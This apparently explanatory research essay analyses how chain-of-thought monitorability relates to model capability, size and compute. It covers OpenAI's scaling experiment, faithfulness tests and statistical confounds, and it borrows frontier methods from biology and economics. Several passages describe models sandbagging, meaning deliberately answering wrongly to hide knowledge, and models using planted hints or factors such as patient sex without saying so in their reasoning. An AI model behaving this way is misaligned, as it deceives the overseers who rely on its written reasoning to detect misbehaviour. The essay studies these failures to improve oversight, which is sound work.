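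OpenAI's score can also be the same for monitors that miss different amounts of misbehaviour. A monitor that catches 64 per cent of misbehaviour and never raises a false alarm scores 0.64, as does one that is right 80 per cent of the time on both good and bad runs. The post points out that these are not equivalent where safety is critical, since the first misses 36 per cent of the misbehaviour.

When misbehaviour is rare, noise can also distort the score. One test measures sandbagging, in which a model deliberately answers questions wrongly to hide what it knows. During a large reinforcement learning run at OpenAI, the score on this test seemed to drop late in training. Guan and colleagues traced the drop to their scoring rule, which kept every problem on which the intervention seemed to increase sandbagging. When the intervention has no real effect, about half of all problems will still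 seem to show an increase by chance. The model had nearly stopped sandbagging by then, so the monitor was losing points for failing to detect sandbagging that mostly hadn't occurred.

Under the revised rule, the testers use 18 of the 30 samples from each condition to decide whether the effect on a problem is large enough to count, and the other 12 to compute the score, so a chance fluctuation in the first group cannot inflate the score. They report no score if fewer than 10 per cent of problems qualify. Too few qualified from about step 600 of the run, and the apparent decline had come from this shortage of data.

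OpenAI's comparison of model sizes predates this correction. If its larger models responded less to the interventions, noise could have lowered their scores in the same way.

### The scaling experiment

OpenAI trained a family of models over two orders of magnitude of pretraining compute, making the models deeper and wider as compute increased. It then trained each model with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. This is closer to an intervention in Woodward's sense than a series of product releases is, because the researchers chose the amount of pretraining and held the later training data fixed. However, model size and pretraining compute increased together, so the experiment does not separate their effects.

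The result was hard to predict. A larger model does more computation per token, so it could do more of its reasoning without writing it down. But a smaller model may be worse at using written reasoning, which could also make it harder to monitor.

The researchers ran each model at several reasoning efforts, a setting that controls how long it reasons before answering. They measured capability as the mean pass rate on GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) and CodeForces (competition programming). Two models rarely had the same pass rate, so the researchers estimated monitorability at equal pass rates by drawing straight lines between each model's measured points. For example, if a model's monitorability is 0.70 at a pass rate of 50% and 0.80 at 70%, its estimated monitorability at 60% is 0.75. The estimate will be off if the true curve bends between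 those points.

In general, a smaller model reasoning for longer could match the capability of a larger model at low reasoning effort while being easier to monitor. The smaller model needed more computation for each answer, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax.

The other two ways of raising capability gave different results. Models that reasoned for longer tended to be more monitorable, so a single model could improve on both measures by using more tokens. In two large reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose early on and then changed little. OpenAI warns that much larger runs could still reduce it, and *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that chain-of-thought monitoring became substantially less effective between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. But the 2025 results already count against a rule that anything that makes a model more capable also makes it harder to oversee.

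### Four things to hold equal

In an invented example, a large model has 40 billion parameters and a small one has 10 billion. Generating a token takes roughly two floating-point operations per parameter.

| Setting | Tokens per answer | Inference compute (10¹⁴ FLOPs) | Capability | Monitorability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, low effort | 2,000 | 1.6 | 60 | 0.60 |
| Large, high effort | 8,000 | 6.4 | 70 | 0.70 |
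| Small, medium effort | 16,000 | 3.2 | 60 | 0.80 |
| Small, high effort | 32,000 | 6.4 | 66 | 0.85 |

A developer who needs a capability of 60 and wants the model that is easiest to oversee should compare models at equal capability. At that level, the small model is easier to oversee, scoring 0.80 against the larger model's 0.60, but it needs twice as much inference compute.

Comparing the models at equal inference compute instead shows how best to use a fixed amount of compute per answer. At 6.4 units, the large model is 4 points more capable and the small one is 0.15 more monitorable, so neither is better on both measures. OpenAI also uses "monitorability tax" for the small loss of capability from using the extra compute on the small model rather than the large one. The two taxes come from the same curves but have different units, so anyone who calls the tax small has to specify which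 one.

Switching from the large model at low effort to the small model at medium effort doubles the inference compute, so the two settings are not on the same frontier.

Measured inference compute depends on whether researchers count memory access as well as arithmetic. A model keeps a record of every earlier token and reads it to generate each new one, so the total data read grows roughly with the square of the chain's length. *Kinetics* (Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) included these reads for models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and found that earlier work had overestimated how efficient small models are at long reasoning. In the Qwen3 family, doubling the number of parameters makes the record only 1.18 times as large, so a smaller model saves little of this memory per token.

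Suppose that reading the record takes up most of the compute in the invented example. The small model has a quarter of the parameters, so its record takes about 72 per cent as much memory per token. With the compute that the large model uses to write 8,000 tokens, the small model could write only about 9,400. It needed 16,000 to reach a capability of 60, so at equal compute it would be more than 10 points behind the large model. Matching the large model at low effort would take about 46 times as much compute instead of twice as much.

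Part of that resource use comes from current engineering. Sadhukhan and colleagues also tested sparse attention, in which the model uses only part of its record of earlier text, and in one test it reached the same accuracy with 8.6 times fewer resources. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that small models that handle images and text gained most from extra inference and could outperform larger ones.

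Comparing models at equal training compute shows which one a developer should have trained. OpenAI's experiment does not allow this comparison because its smaller models received less pretraining compute. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) fixed both the training and inference budgets, and found that the best choice shifted to smaller models trained on far more text than the usual 20 tokens per parameter. In the example, training the large model on 800 billion tokens takes as much compute as training the small one on 3.2 trillion. The small model might then reach a capability of 60 in fewer than 16,000 reasoning tokens, which would lower the tax, but its shorter reasoning might also be less informative. The paper studied models of under a billion parameters that made repeated attempts at each problem, and it did not measure monitorability.

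A small model also takes less compute to train, which can offset the extra compute it uses on longer answers. At 20 tokens per parameter, pretraining takes about 1.9 × 10²³ operations for the large model and 0.12 × 10²³ for the small one. At a capability of 60, the small model uses an extra 1.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per answer, so its training saving would be used up after about 1.1 billion answers. The small model could therefore use less compute overall in a specialised product but much more in a popular chatbot.

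Someone waiting for an answer may care more about time than computation, but OpenAI left waiting time out of its comparison. In the example, even if the small model wrote four times as fast, it would take twice as long as the large one to reach a capability of 60. When there is a deadline, one long chain is often a poor use of the hardware. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared one long chain with a majority vote over many shorter attempts run in parallel. On a model of 32 billion parameters, the long chain needed one-ninth as many tokens for the same accuracy but took 1.6 times as long. Matching on waiting time would therefore favour parallel attempts, and we can't infer from OpenAI's finding about longer chains whether many short ones would give a monitor as much information.

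In machine learning, rankings often depend on the measure of efficiency. Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021), in *The Efficiency Misnomer*, found that the ranking of three transformer designs reversed between two such measures. They also warn that a method that reaches one level of quality faster may never reach a slightly higher one. A comparison at one level of capability therefore may not hold at a higher level. If the small model in the example stops improving at 66, it has no setting to compare with the large model at 70. At the highest capability a model family can reach, there is no smaller model to switch to, so a developer who needs that capability cannot gain monitorability this way. To find out whether the tax grows with capability, researchers would have to measure it at several levels for which smaller alternatives exist.

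### Matching on the length of the reasoning

Developers who have since run the released tests have not always matched models on capability or compute. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam with GLM-5.3-Flash at similar output lengths, because longer outputs are often easier to monitor. Beam scored about 0.90 on a test of whether models defer to an authority's suggested answer, while GLM-5.3-Flash scored between 0.5 and 0.6. The two models were level on the process tests. The same frontier model served as monitor throughout, which matters because OpenAI found that more capable monitors generally do better with the same model's reasoning.

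Matching on length shows whether one model's writing is more informative than the same amount of another's. It would be the wrong choice for OpenAI's comparison, since the small model is easier to monitor at least partly because it writes more, and matching on length would remove that advantage.

Researchers sometimes can't compare models at equal chain length. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) compared Google's Gemma 4 with DiffusionGemma, a related model that drafts and revises many tokens at once. The two were similarly monitorable, but DiffusionGemma's chains were shorter, and neither model lets developers set a reasoning budget. Engels and colleagues expected the shorter chains to make DiffusionGemma less monitorable, so it might have done better at equal length. They also had to drop five intervention datasets because at least one of the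 models barely responded to the interventions, and the only released outcome-property test because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved on it. The similar result therefore covers only behaviours that both models displayed.

The extra compute for monitorability also depends on how often a developer needs it. OpenAI asked models follow-up questions about their answers, such as whether they had made meaningful use of a hint, and gave the monitor the models' new reasoning. This generally improved monitoring, especially when the original reasoning effort was low. If a developer questioned 5 per cent of answers, and each follow-up used as much compute as the answer, average compute would rise by 5 per cent. The results are preliminary, and the developer would still have to choose the right answers to question.

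### When equal scores hide unequal capability

Two models with the same measured capability may not have the same true capability. *Lord's Paradox in a Continuous Setting and a Regression Artifact* describes this problem in studies that compare children with equal scores on a first test. A score mixes ability with luck, so a middling score probably reflects bad luck for a child from a strong group and good luck for a child from a weak one.

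The same happens with models. Suppose a tester has many settings of a large model, with true capabilities averaging 70, and many settings of a small one, averaging 50. Within each model the true values have a standard deviation of 5 points, and each measurement has a standard error of 5. Half the variation in measured scores within each model is then noise, so the reliability of the score is 0.5. The best estimate of a setting's true capability lies halfway between its measured score and its model's average. For two settings that both measure 60, that gives

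large: 70 + 0.5 × (60 − 70) = 65

small: 50 + 0.5 × (60 − 50) = 55.

The apparent tie hides a gap of 10 points. In general, the hidden gap is (1 − reliability) times the difference between the averages, so it would be 6 points at a reliability of 0.7 and 2 points at 0.9. Simulations in *Propensity score-based estimators with multiple error-prone covariates* (2017) also show the bias shrinking as reliability approaches 1.

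If monitorability fell by 0.01 for each point of capability and size had no effect of its own, the small model would seem 0.10 more monitorable than the large one at a measured capability of 60. This would look like evidence that small models are easier to oversee at equal capability, even though the two models' actual capabilities differed.

In OpenAI's experiment the bias probably runs the other way, because monitorability and capability both tend to rise with reasoning effort. Suppose each point of capability gained by reasoning adds 0.01 to monitorability, and the small model is 0.20 more monitorable than the large one when both have a true capability of 60. If measurement error led a tester to match the small model at a true 55 with the large one at a true 65, the advantage would appear to be only 0.10. Noise of this kind would make OpenAI's result look weaker than it is, though an unlucky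 benchmark or training run could still push it in either direction.

Two of OpenAI's three capability benchmarks are small. According to Wang and colleagues, AIME 2025 has 30 problems and GPQA-Diamond has 198. At a 50 per cent pass rate with one attempt per problem, the standard errors are about 9 and 3.6 points. The average of the three benchmarks would have a standard error of at least 3.3 points, even if the CodeForces score were exact. Repeated attempts reduce the error, and giving every model the same problems cancels some of the error from the choice of problems when models are compared.

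Retesting the matched settings on new problems would also show that the tie in the example is false, since the second measurements would average 65 for the large model and 55 for the small one. Matching without such a check can bias the comparison. *Confounding and regression adjustment in difference‐in‐differences studies* notes that matching on earlier outcomes reduces bias in some settings and creates it in others.

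### What several runs per size would add

OpenAI trained each model only once. The medium-sized model was well off the trend in monitorability, which the researchers think may reflect variation between training runs. Testing on more problems or at more reasoning-effort settings would not show whether this is the cause, because every point on a model's curve comes from the same trained weights, and chance in training could shift the whole curve.

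Estimating the variation between training runs requires more than one run per model size. Suppose the small model's monitorability is 0.80 and the large one's is 0.70 at equal capability, and that repeated training runs have a standard deviation of 0.05. With one run of each, the difference of 0.10 has a standard error of about 0.07, so chance could easily produce it. With four runs of each, the standard error falls to about 0.035, and the difference is nearly three times the standard error.

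Repeating the medium model's run would be especially useful. If the new runs fell on both sides of the trend, the original result was probably a fluke. But if they all fell on the same side, monitorability would not change smoothly with size, so a developer could not assume that the next smaller model would be easier to oversee.

New runs of the same recipe would not show whether the result depends on the recipe. OpenAI measured capability on mathematics, science and coding, the same kinds of task it used for reinforcement learning, and says the trade-off may differ on less familiar tasks. Long reasoning helps in these subjects but not everywhere. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* found that extra inference lowered scores on tests that require only perception. A small model that catches up in mathematics by writing 16,000 tokens may still be behind on tasks where writing more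 doesn't help. A replication could vary the reinforcement learning tasks between runs and match the models on a wider set of benchmarks. If the small models then needed eight times the computation to catch up instead of twice, or never caught up, the tax measured on mathematics and code would understate the tax for a general-purpose model.

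## Reliance on written reasoning across 25 open models: when correlations mislead

OpenAI could run a controlled experiment because it trained its own models. Most researchers cannot afford that, so they test existing models to see whether the more capable ones are harder to oversee. These studies disagree even about the direction of the relationship. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that larger models depended less on their written reasoning in most of the tasks tested. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) found that larger models depended on it more.

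If a model would give the same answer whatever reasoning it wrote, a monitor has little reason to trust that reasoning. Researchers call written reasoning faithful when it reflects the process that produced the answer, and the answer's dependence on the reasoning is one of several things they measure as faithfulness.

### Two tests of dependence

Lanham and colleagues asked a series of models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters multiple-choice questions, with and without written reasoning, and counted how often the answer changed. If the answer stayed the same, the model may have already settled on it and added the reasoning as a justification. On seven of eight tasks, the model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the one with 175 billion. Among models with up to 13 billion parameters, larger ones generally changed their answers more often, probably because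 the smallest models could not yet make use of written reasoning.

Question difficulty explains much of this. On easy school science questions, the largest model was right 96 per cent of the time with or without reasoning, so the reasoning had almost nothing to change. On algebra word problems, reasoning raised its accuracy from 28 to 43 per cent and changed the answer more than 60 per cent of the time. In Lanham and colleagues' tests on addition problems, reasoning changed the answer less often for larger models and for easier sums.

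Xin chose a task that models cannot do without writing out the steps. Four numbered boxes hold the letters A to D, and the prompt lists between 2 and 24 swaps. The model writes which letter is in each box after every swap, then gives the final arrangement. A transformer can do only a fixed number of operations in sequence before it writes the next token, so it should be unable to work through a long list of swaps silently. Xin checked this by asking for the final arrangement alone. Twelve models had tracked the boxes reliably enough in writing to count as capable. Without writing the steps, they were right an average of 4.1 per cent of the time on problems with four or more swaps. Guessing among the 24 possible arrangements would be right 4.2 per cent of the time.

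To test whether a model depends on its written steps, Xin changes one of them. Suppose the boxes start as A B C D and the first swap exchanges boxes 1 and 2, giving B A C D. Xin replaces that line with another valid arrangement, say C A B D, and lets the model continue. If the second swap exchanges boxes 3 and 4, a model working from the edited line will write C A D B. A model that ignores the line and recomputes from the start will write B A D C. The follows-edit rate is the share of edited runs in which the continuation and the answer both match the edited line. Xin can compute the continuation that follows from the edit exactly, so scoring doesn't require judging what the model was thinking.

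Xin ran 25 open models (one of them a compressed copy of another) on 1,800 problems under four conditions, for 7,200 items per model. In Alibaba's Qwen3 family, the follows-edit rate rose from 16–18 per cent at 0.6 billion parameters to 97–100 per cent at 14 billion. It also rose with size in Google's Gemma 3 (27, 85 and 98 per cent) and Meta's Llama 3 (7, 29 and 73 per cent).

Capability predicted the follows-edit rate better than size did. Xin measures capability by step accuracy, the share of unedited runs in which every arrangement before the point where the edit would go is correct. The correlation between step accuracy and the follows-edit rate was 0.99 across all 25 models. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters and a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion had nearly the same step accuracy, and both followed the edit about 85 per cent of the time.

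### Dependence or skill

A model counts as following the edit only if it carries out every remaining swap correctly. Suppose two models both work entirely from the written line, but one gets each swap right 95 per cent of the time and the other 99.9 per cent. With 12 swaps left, the first will count as following the edit in 54 per cent of runs and the second in 99 per cent, although they depend on the writing equally.

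A model that cannot track the boxes cannot carry an edit forward either, so Xin also reports the rate on only those problems where the model's own unedited steps were correct up to the edit. Among the 12 capable models, this rate still rose with size (rank correlation ρ = 0.80). Xin concludes that a small model's answer depends less on its steps even when it gets the steps right.

That conclusion is too strong. The restriction covers mistakes before the edit, and a weaker model can still make mistakes after it. Here is what happened in all the edited runs for five of the models, each in its post-trained version (the one with further training after pretraining):

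| Model | Followed the edit | Returned to the true arrangement | Other wrong arrangements | No readable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 18% | 3% | 55% | 24% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 85% | 1% | 7% | 6% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 29% | 2% | 15% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 73% | 2% | 12% | 13% |

A model that ignored its written steps because it had worked out the answer another way would return to the true arrangement. Models of every size hardly ever did this. The small models mostly made mistakes or produced unreadable output. Among runs that either followed the edit or returned to the true arrangement, even the smallest Qwen3 model followed the edit about six times out of seven.

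The experiment shows that larger models carry a written state forward more accurately, but it is weak evidence that smaller models depend less on the writing. A better control would compare each model's follows-edit rate with how often it finishes correctly from the same point when the line is unedited.

The correlation of 0.99 is also partly due to the range of models. Eight of the 25 are versions of OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, and none had a step accuracy above 20 per cent. Ten others, excluding the compressed copy, scored above 85 per cent. Among those ten, Xin's published figures give a correlation of about 0.82.

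Xin's most solid result for oversight is that no model up to 14 billion parameters could do four swaps without writing them down. A law that more capable models always need their written reasoning less would have to exclude tasks like this one, at least at these sizes. That exclusion may not last, because on two-swap problems, accuracy without written steps rose from 9 per cent in the smallest post-trained Qwen3 model to 58 per cent in the largest. Xin recommends tracking this accuracy, and expects dependence on short chains to fall eventually as it rises.

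### Why the sign changes from study to study

The two results are compatible if models depend on writing when a problem is too hard to do silently. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) supports this for easier questions. It tested DeepSeek-R1 models on a general-knowledge benchmark using probes, which are small classifiers that predict a model's final answer from its internal values. At the start of the reasoning, the probes predicted the answer more accurately for larger models. In the first half of the reasoning, the gap between what a probe and a monitor reading the text could detect was smaller for small models, which suggests that their writing matched their internal state more closely.

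But the effect of difficulty depends on the measure. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* found models less monitorable on harder tests, which seems to contradict the idea that models write more honestly about harder problems. Most of its tests use planted hints, and the paper suggests that a model that cannot derive an answer may use the hint without mentioning it. A model can therefore rely heavily on its written reasoning and still leave out something that influenced it.

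*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) describes a difficult medical diagnosis task for which models need written reasoning. The patient's sex strongly affected the answer, but the reasoning almost never mentioned it. The paper reports failures of this general kind in four models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 4 families. Xin's edited-step test would not detect such an omission because it only changes what the model wrote.

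Even small changes to a measure can alter the result. In *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) repeated Lanham's test on three other families of models. They noticed that a weak model may pick the same letter on nearly every question. Its answer will then rarely change when it adds reasoning, so it will look unfaithful when it is only guessing. To correct for this, they divided the share of unchanged answers by the share of questions on which the model picked the same letter after they shuffled the choices.

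The adjustment can make two models with the same raw score look very different. Suppose a weak and a strong model both keep their answer on 80 per cent of questions. After shuffling, the weak model still picks the same letter 80 per cent of the time, so its adjusted score is 1. The strong model follows the right answer to its new position and picks the same letter only 30 per cent of the time, so its adjusted score is about 2.7.

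Before the correction, accuracy explained 2.5 per cent of the variation in unfaithfulness across models and tasks. Afterwards it explained 74 per cent, with the more accurate models looking less faithful. Xin presents the correlation of 0.99 as a sharper version of this finding, but it has the opposite sign, since the more accurate models in Xin's data depend more on their written reasoning. Bentham and colleagues took the close fit as a sign that the test was mostly measuring accuracy, not that accurate models reason less faithfully. Similar doubts apply to the follows-edit rate.

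Other researchers test whether an explanation mentions what affected the answer. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) inserted single words into classification problems and checked whether the words that changed a model's answer also appeared in its explanation. In one case, adding "greyish" to the description of a building moved a model from almost certain of one answer to 94 per cent sure of another, and its explanation did not mention the word. Across 75 models from 13 families, larger and more capable models did better on every version of the test. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models had to edit a text so that their own verdict on it would change. Larger models were better at this too, with a correlation of 0.87 between size and success. An explanation can pass tests like these even if the model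 wrote it after deciding, so these findings do not contradict Lanham's result.

The choice of models also matters, because a trend in one model family may not appear in others. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanations help others predict what it will do. The explanations became steadily more helpful with size across six Qwen3 models and tended to do so in Gemma 3, but there was no clear trend among proprietary models.

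Families with different training can also differ greatly at the same size. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) compares a MiniMax model with a Qwen3.5 model, both of which use 10 billion parameters per token. By the paper's measure, written steps were necessary 37 per cent of the time for the MiniMax model and never for the Qwen3.5 model. The paper attributes the difference to reinforcement learning on reasoning. Xin found that post-training made almost no difference to Qwen3 models of 4 billion parameters or more, but had switched off their long-reasoning mode, where such training may matter most. According to Xin, Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of 12 open reasoning models, found that training method and family were better predictors than size of whether a model acknowledged a hint.

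The same caution applies to results that favour a trade-off. *MonitorBench* (2026), a benchmark for monitoring written reasoning, found that more capable models tend to be less monitorable. But *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) notes that monitorability in that benchmark was lower when a planted cue mainly affected the final answer than when an added condition shaped the reasoning. A benchmark with a different mix of these cases could give a different overall score. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* found only weak correlations, some positive and some negative, and concludes that monitorability is "orthogonal to capability" and depends strongly on the training data. In the first 300 steps of reinforcement learning, training on instruction-following tasks raised monitorability by up to 0.17, while training on science raised it by only 0.06.

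### A strict trade-off behind a positive correlation

Even if every study found more capable models easier to oversee, there could still be a trade-off. Biologists have studied the same problem in animals. An animal that uses energy to raise young cannot use the same energy to stay alive, so reproduction and survival should trade off. Yet in the wild, the animals that reproduce most are often also the ones that survive best. In 1986, van Noordwijk and de Jong explained that both can be true because animals differ in how much they have to divide, as well as in how they divide it. In the same way, people with expensive houses tend to have expensive cars, although nobody can spend the same money on both.

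In their model, each individual has a budget *T* and puts a share *B* of it into one trait, which leaves (1 − *B*)*T* for the other. For oversight, *T* could stand for everything a developer puts into a model, including computation, data and engineering work, with *BT* going to capability and the rest to oversight. Suppose three developers choose as follows:

| Budget *T* | Share for capability *B* | Capability *BT* | Oversight (1 − *B*)*T* |
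|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 20 | 0.6 | 12 | 8 |
| 40 | 0.7 | 28 | 12 |

Within every budget, each extra point of capability takes away a point of oversight. Yet the most capable model is also the easiest to oversee, and the two columns have a correlation of 0.99, as high as Xin's. The larger developers give oversight a smaller share of the budget, but their budgets are so much larger that oversight still rises, which hides the trade-off.

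How much budgets must vary to hide the trade-off depends on how much the shares vary. If *B* and *T* vary independently, the covariance of the two traits, which has the same sign as their correlation, is

E[*B*(1 − *B*)] · E[*T*²] − E[*B*] · E[1 − *B*] · E[*T*]²,

where E stands for an average. Write *μ* for each mean and *σ*² for each variance. Then E[*B*(1 − *B*)] is *μ_B*(1 − *μ_B*) − *σ_B*², and E[*T*²] is *μ_T*² + *σ_T*². The covariance becomes

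*μ_B*(1 − *μ_B*)*σ_T*² − *σ_B*²(*μ_T*² + *σ_T*²),

which is positive when

*σ_T*² / (*μ_T*² + *σ_T*²) > *σ_B*² / [*μ_B*(1 − *μ_B*)].

The left side grows with the variation in budgets and the right side with the variation in shares. If the share given to capability averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the right side is 0.04. The correlation is then positive if the standard deviation of budgets is more than about 20 per cent of their mean. The largest Qwen3 model in Xin's study has more than 20 times as many parameters as the smallest, so if budgets grow even roughly in proportion to model size, they will easily vary enough to make the correlation positive.

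When budgets are nearly equal, the trade-off is visible. If budgets of 19, 20 and 21 have shares of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 going to the first quantity and the rest going to the second, the resulting pairs are (5.7, 13.3), (10, 10) and (14.7, 6.3), so the second quantity falls as the first rises.

A negative correlation can mislead too. In the three-developer example, suppose the shares are 0.4, 0.75 and 0.9, so that *B* rises steeply with *T*. The models are then at (4, 6), (15, 5) and (36, 4). Across these models, oversight falls by 2 points while capability rises by 32, so the trade-off looks very mild, although the exchange within each budget is still one for one. The correlation could also be negative without any trade-off if developers of the most capable models happened to use training data that made the reasoning harder to follow. This could explain *MonitorBench*'s finding.

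The arithmetic starts from an assumed trade-off and shows that a correlation across models may not reveal it, so it isn't evidence that capability and oversight draw on one budget. Xin's figures would look much the same if there were no trade-off.

### Data that would reveal it

One remedy is to record the budgets. In the example, oversight equals the budget minus capability in every row, so an analyst who knew *T* would see the trade-off. Budgets are hard to observe for real models because developers often do not publish how much computation they used, and a count of operations leaves out improvements in the training recipe, which also increase what a developer can achieve.

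The other remedy is to vary the share within one budget. A developer with 20 units could train three models with shares of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, giving (8, 12), (12, 8) and (16, 4). Gao and colleagues did something similar when they varied the number of nonzero weights in models of the same total size. Most collections of released models lack such variation. The closest example in Xin's collection is the pair of Qwen3 models at each size, one before and one after post-training. At 8 billion parameters, the post-trained model was less accurate, at 89 per cent against 98. It also followed the edit very slightly more often, but that difference is within the margin of error.

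Biologists create variation of this kind by moving chicks between nests. *No evidence for a trade-off between reproduction and survival* (Winder, Simons and Burke, 2025) combined 58 results from such experiments with 20 from birds left alone. Birds that naturally laid more eggs survived better, but birds with extra chicks to raise survived worse. The two effects were about the same size, and each was clearly different from zero only when the researchers measured the change as a proportion of the species' usual clutch. According to *Understanding immune function as a pace of life trait requires environmental context*, differences in resources are usually less of a problem when biologists compare averages for whole species, but only experiments can expose a trade-off unequivocally. Averaging over model families would not help much if some developers have larger budgets at every model size.

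The bird experiments also show that a hidden trade-off may be small. When Winder and colleagues projected the effect on lifetime reproduction, the harm from raising a larger brood was negligible unless the birds had to raise more young than their species normally ever does. An oversight tax could likewise be real but too small to matter until a developer pushes capability beyond the usual range.

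*Monitorability as a Free Gift* contains two experiments that come closer to what is needed, because each starts from a single 1.5-billion-parameter model and changes one thing about its reinforcement learning on mathematics. In the first, raising the maximum response length during training from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens improved performance slightly and lowered average monitorability from 0.36 to 0.29, as a trade-off would predict. In the second, training on hard problems gave lower monitorability than training on easy ones (0.21 versus 0.39) and much worse performance, so both fell.

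The first result could be movement along the frontier, but longer responses take more computation to generate, so the budget was not quite fixed. The researchers could keep the budget fixed by giving the runs with longer responses fewer training steps. The second result looks like the effect of a poor recipe, which puts a model inside the frontier.

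## Productivity in industrial countries: separating a frontier shift from catching up

A model trained with a poor recipe can become both more capable and easier to oversee if its developer adopts a better recipe that already exists. A country can likewise become more productive by copying methods already in use abroad. But its output can also grow faster than its labour and capital because the best methods have improved. In *Productivity Growth, Technical Progress, and Efficiency Change in Industrialized Countries*, Färe, Grosskopf and colleagues (1994) estimated how much each contributed to productivity growth in 17 OECD countries from 1979 to 1988.

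Growth rates alone don't show how much of a country's productivity growth came from improvements in the best methods and how much came from catching up to them. In the United States, productivity grew slightly faster than average, and all of the growth came from improvements in the best methods. Japan's productivity grew fastest, and almost half of that growth came from catching up.

### Solow's distinction and the distance function

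The economist Robert Solow published the underlying distinction in 1957. A production function gives the output *Q* that an economy can get from its capital *K* and labour *L*:

*Q* = *A*(*t*) · *f*(*K*, *L*),

where *A*(*t*) is the level of technology at time *t*. A country that adds machines moves along the function. If *A* rises, the same machines and workers produce more, so the function itself shifts. Suppose output per worker grows by 2.5 per cent while capital per worker grows by 3 per cent, and that much extra capital normally adds 1 per cent to output. One point of the growth is then movement along the function, and the other 1.5 points are a shift.

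Moving along Solow's production function means changing the inputs, while moving along a frontier of capability and oversight means changing the balance between two outputs. These two kinds of movement therefore need separate treatment.

According to Sember, in *The Solow-Pasinetti debate on the measurement of productivity*, the economist Luigi Pasinetti rejected the distinction, partly because capital and labour are not symmetrical inputs. Industry produces capital goods, so technical progress changes the machines as well as what people can make with them. AI raises a similar complication because developers use existing models to produce training data for new ones.

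Solow's calculation also leaves no room for waste. If a country stops using its machines badly, *A* appears to rise even though the best methods are no better than before. To separate the two, Färe and colleagues measure each country's distance from a frontier. For inputs *x* and outputs *y*, the distance function is

*D_t*(*x*, *y*) = the smallest *θ* > 0 for which (*x*, *y*/*θ*) is attainable in period *t*.

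If a country produces 80 when the best methods would give 100 from the same inputs, *D* is 0.8. A country on the frontier has a *D* of 1. *D* can exceed 1 when output from a later period is compared with an earlier frontier, because the earlier methods may not have been able to produce that much from the same inputs.

Write *D_t*(*t*+1) for the later observation measured against the earlier frontier, and so on. The Malmquist index of productivity change is

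*M* = [ *D_t*(*t*+1)/*D_t*(*t*) × *D*_{*t*+1}(*t*+1)/*D*_{*t*+1}(*t*) ]^(1/2).

The first ratio measures the change against the old frontier and the second measures it against the new one. The two can disagree, so the index takes their geometric mean. Rearranging the terms gives *M* = efficiency change × technical change, where

efficiency change = *D*_{*t*+1}(*t*+1)/*D_t*(*t*)

technical change = [ *D_t*(*t*+1)/*D*_{*t*+1}(*t*+1) × *D_t*(*t*)/*D*_{*t*+1}(*t*) ]^(1/2).

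Efficiency change is a country's catching up with the frontier (or falling behind it), and technical change is the shift of the frontier. For example, suppose a country's inputs stay the same, its output rises from 80 to 99, and the best attainable output rises from 100 to 110. The country goes from 80 to 90 per cent of the frontier, so efficiency change is 0.9/0.8 = 1.125. The frontier rises by 10 per cent, so technical change is 1.1. Their product is 1.2375, which is the ratio of new output to old, 99/80.

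### Estimating the frontier

Färe and colleagues estimated the frontier using data envelopment analysis (DEA), which builds it from the best observed performers. Bolós, Benítez and Coll-Serrano (2025), in *Conventional and Fuzzy Data Envelopment Analysis with deaR*, set out the calculation as a linear program, a type of optimisation in which the goal and the constraints are all linear. With compute *x* as the input and capability *c* and oversight *o* as the outputs, the program for one model is:

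maximise *η*

subject to Σ*λ_j* *x_j* ≤ *x*, Σ*λ_j* *c_j* ≥ *ηc*, Σ*λ_j* *o_j* ≥ *ηo*, and every *λ_j* ≥ 0.

The weights *λ_j* combine the observed models into an imaginary one. The program finds the combination that uses no more compute than the model under test and multiplies both of that model's outputs by the largest possible factor *η*. The distance is 1/*η*.

This version assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling the input allows twice the output. Requiring the weights to add up to 1 removes that assumption. Both versions treat mixtures of observed performers as attainable. This is reasonable for AI if a developer can send some tasks to one model and the rest to another, and if each score is an average over tasks.

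DEA has no term for luck, so a country with an unusually good year can raise the frontier for everyone else. Stochastic frontier analysis, which dates from 1977, instead fits an equation such as

ln *y* = ln *f*(*x*) + *v* − *u*.

*Goodness-of-fit tests for stochastic frontier models based on the characteristic function* (2022) describes *v* as random noise beyond a firm's control and *u* ≥ 0 as the firm's inefficiency. Noise can raise or lower output, but inefficiency can only lower it, and this asymmetry lets the analyst estimate how much of each there is. Suppose *v* is normally distributed around zero and *u* follows the positive half of the same distribution. If a firm is 10 per cent below the fitted line (in logarithms), the most likely split is 5 points of inefficiency and 5 of noise. DEA would attribute any shortfall from its frontier entirely to inefficiency.

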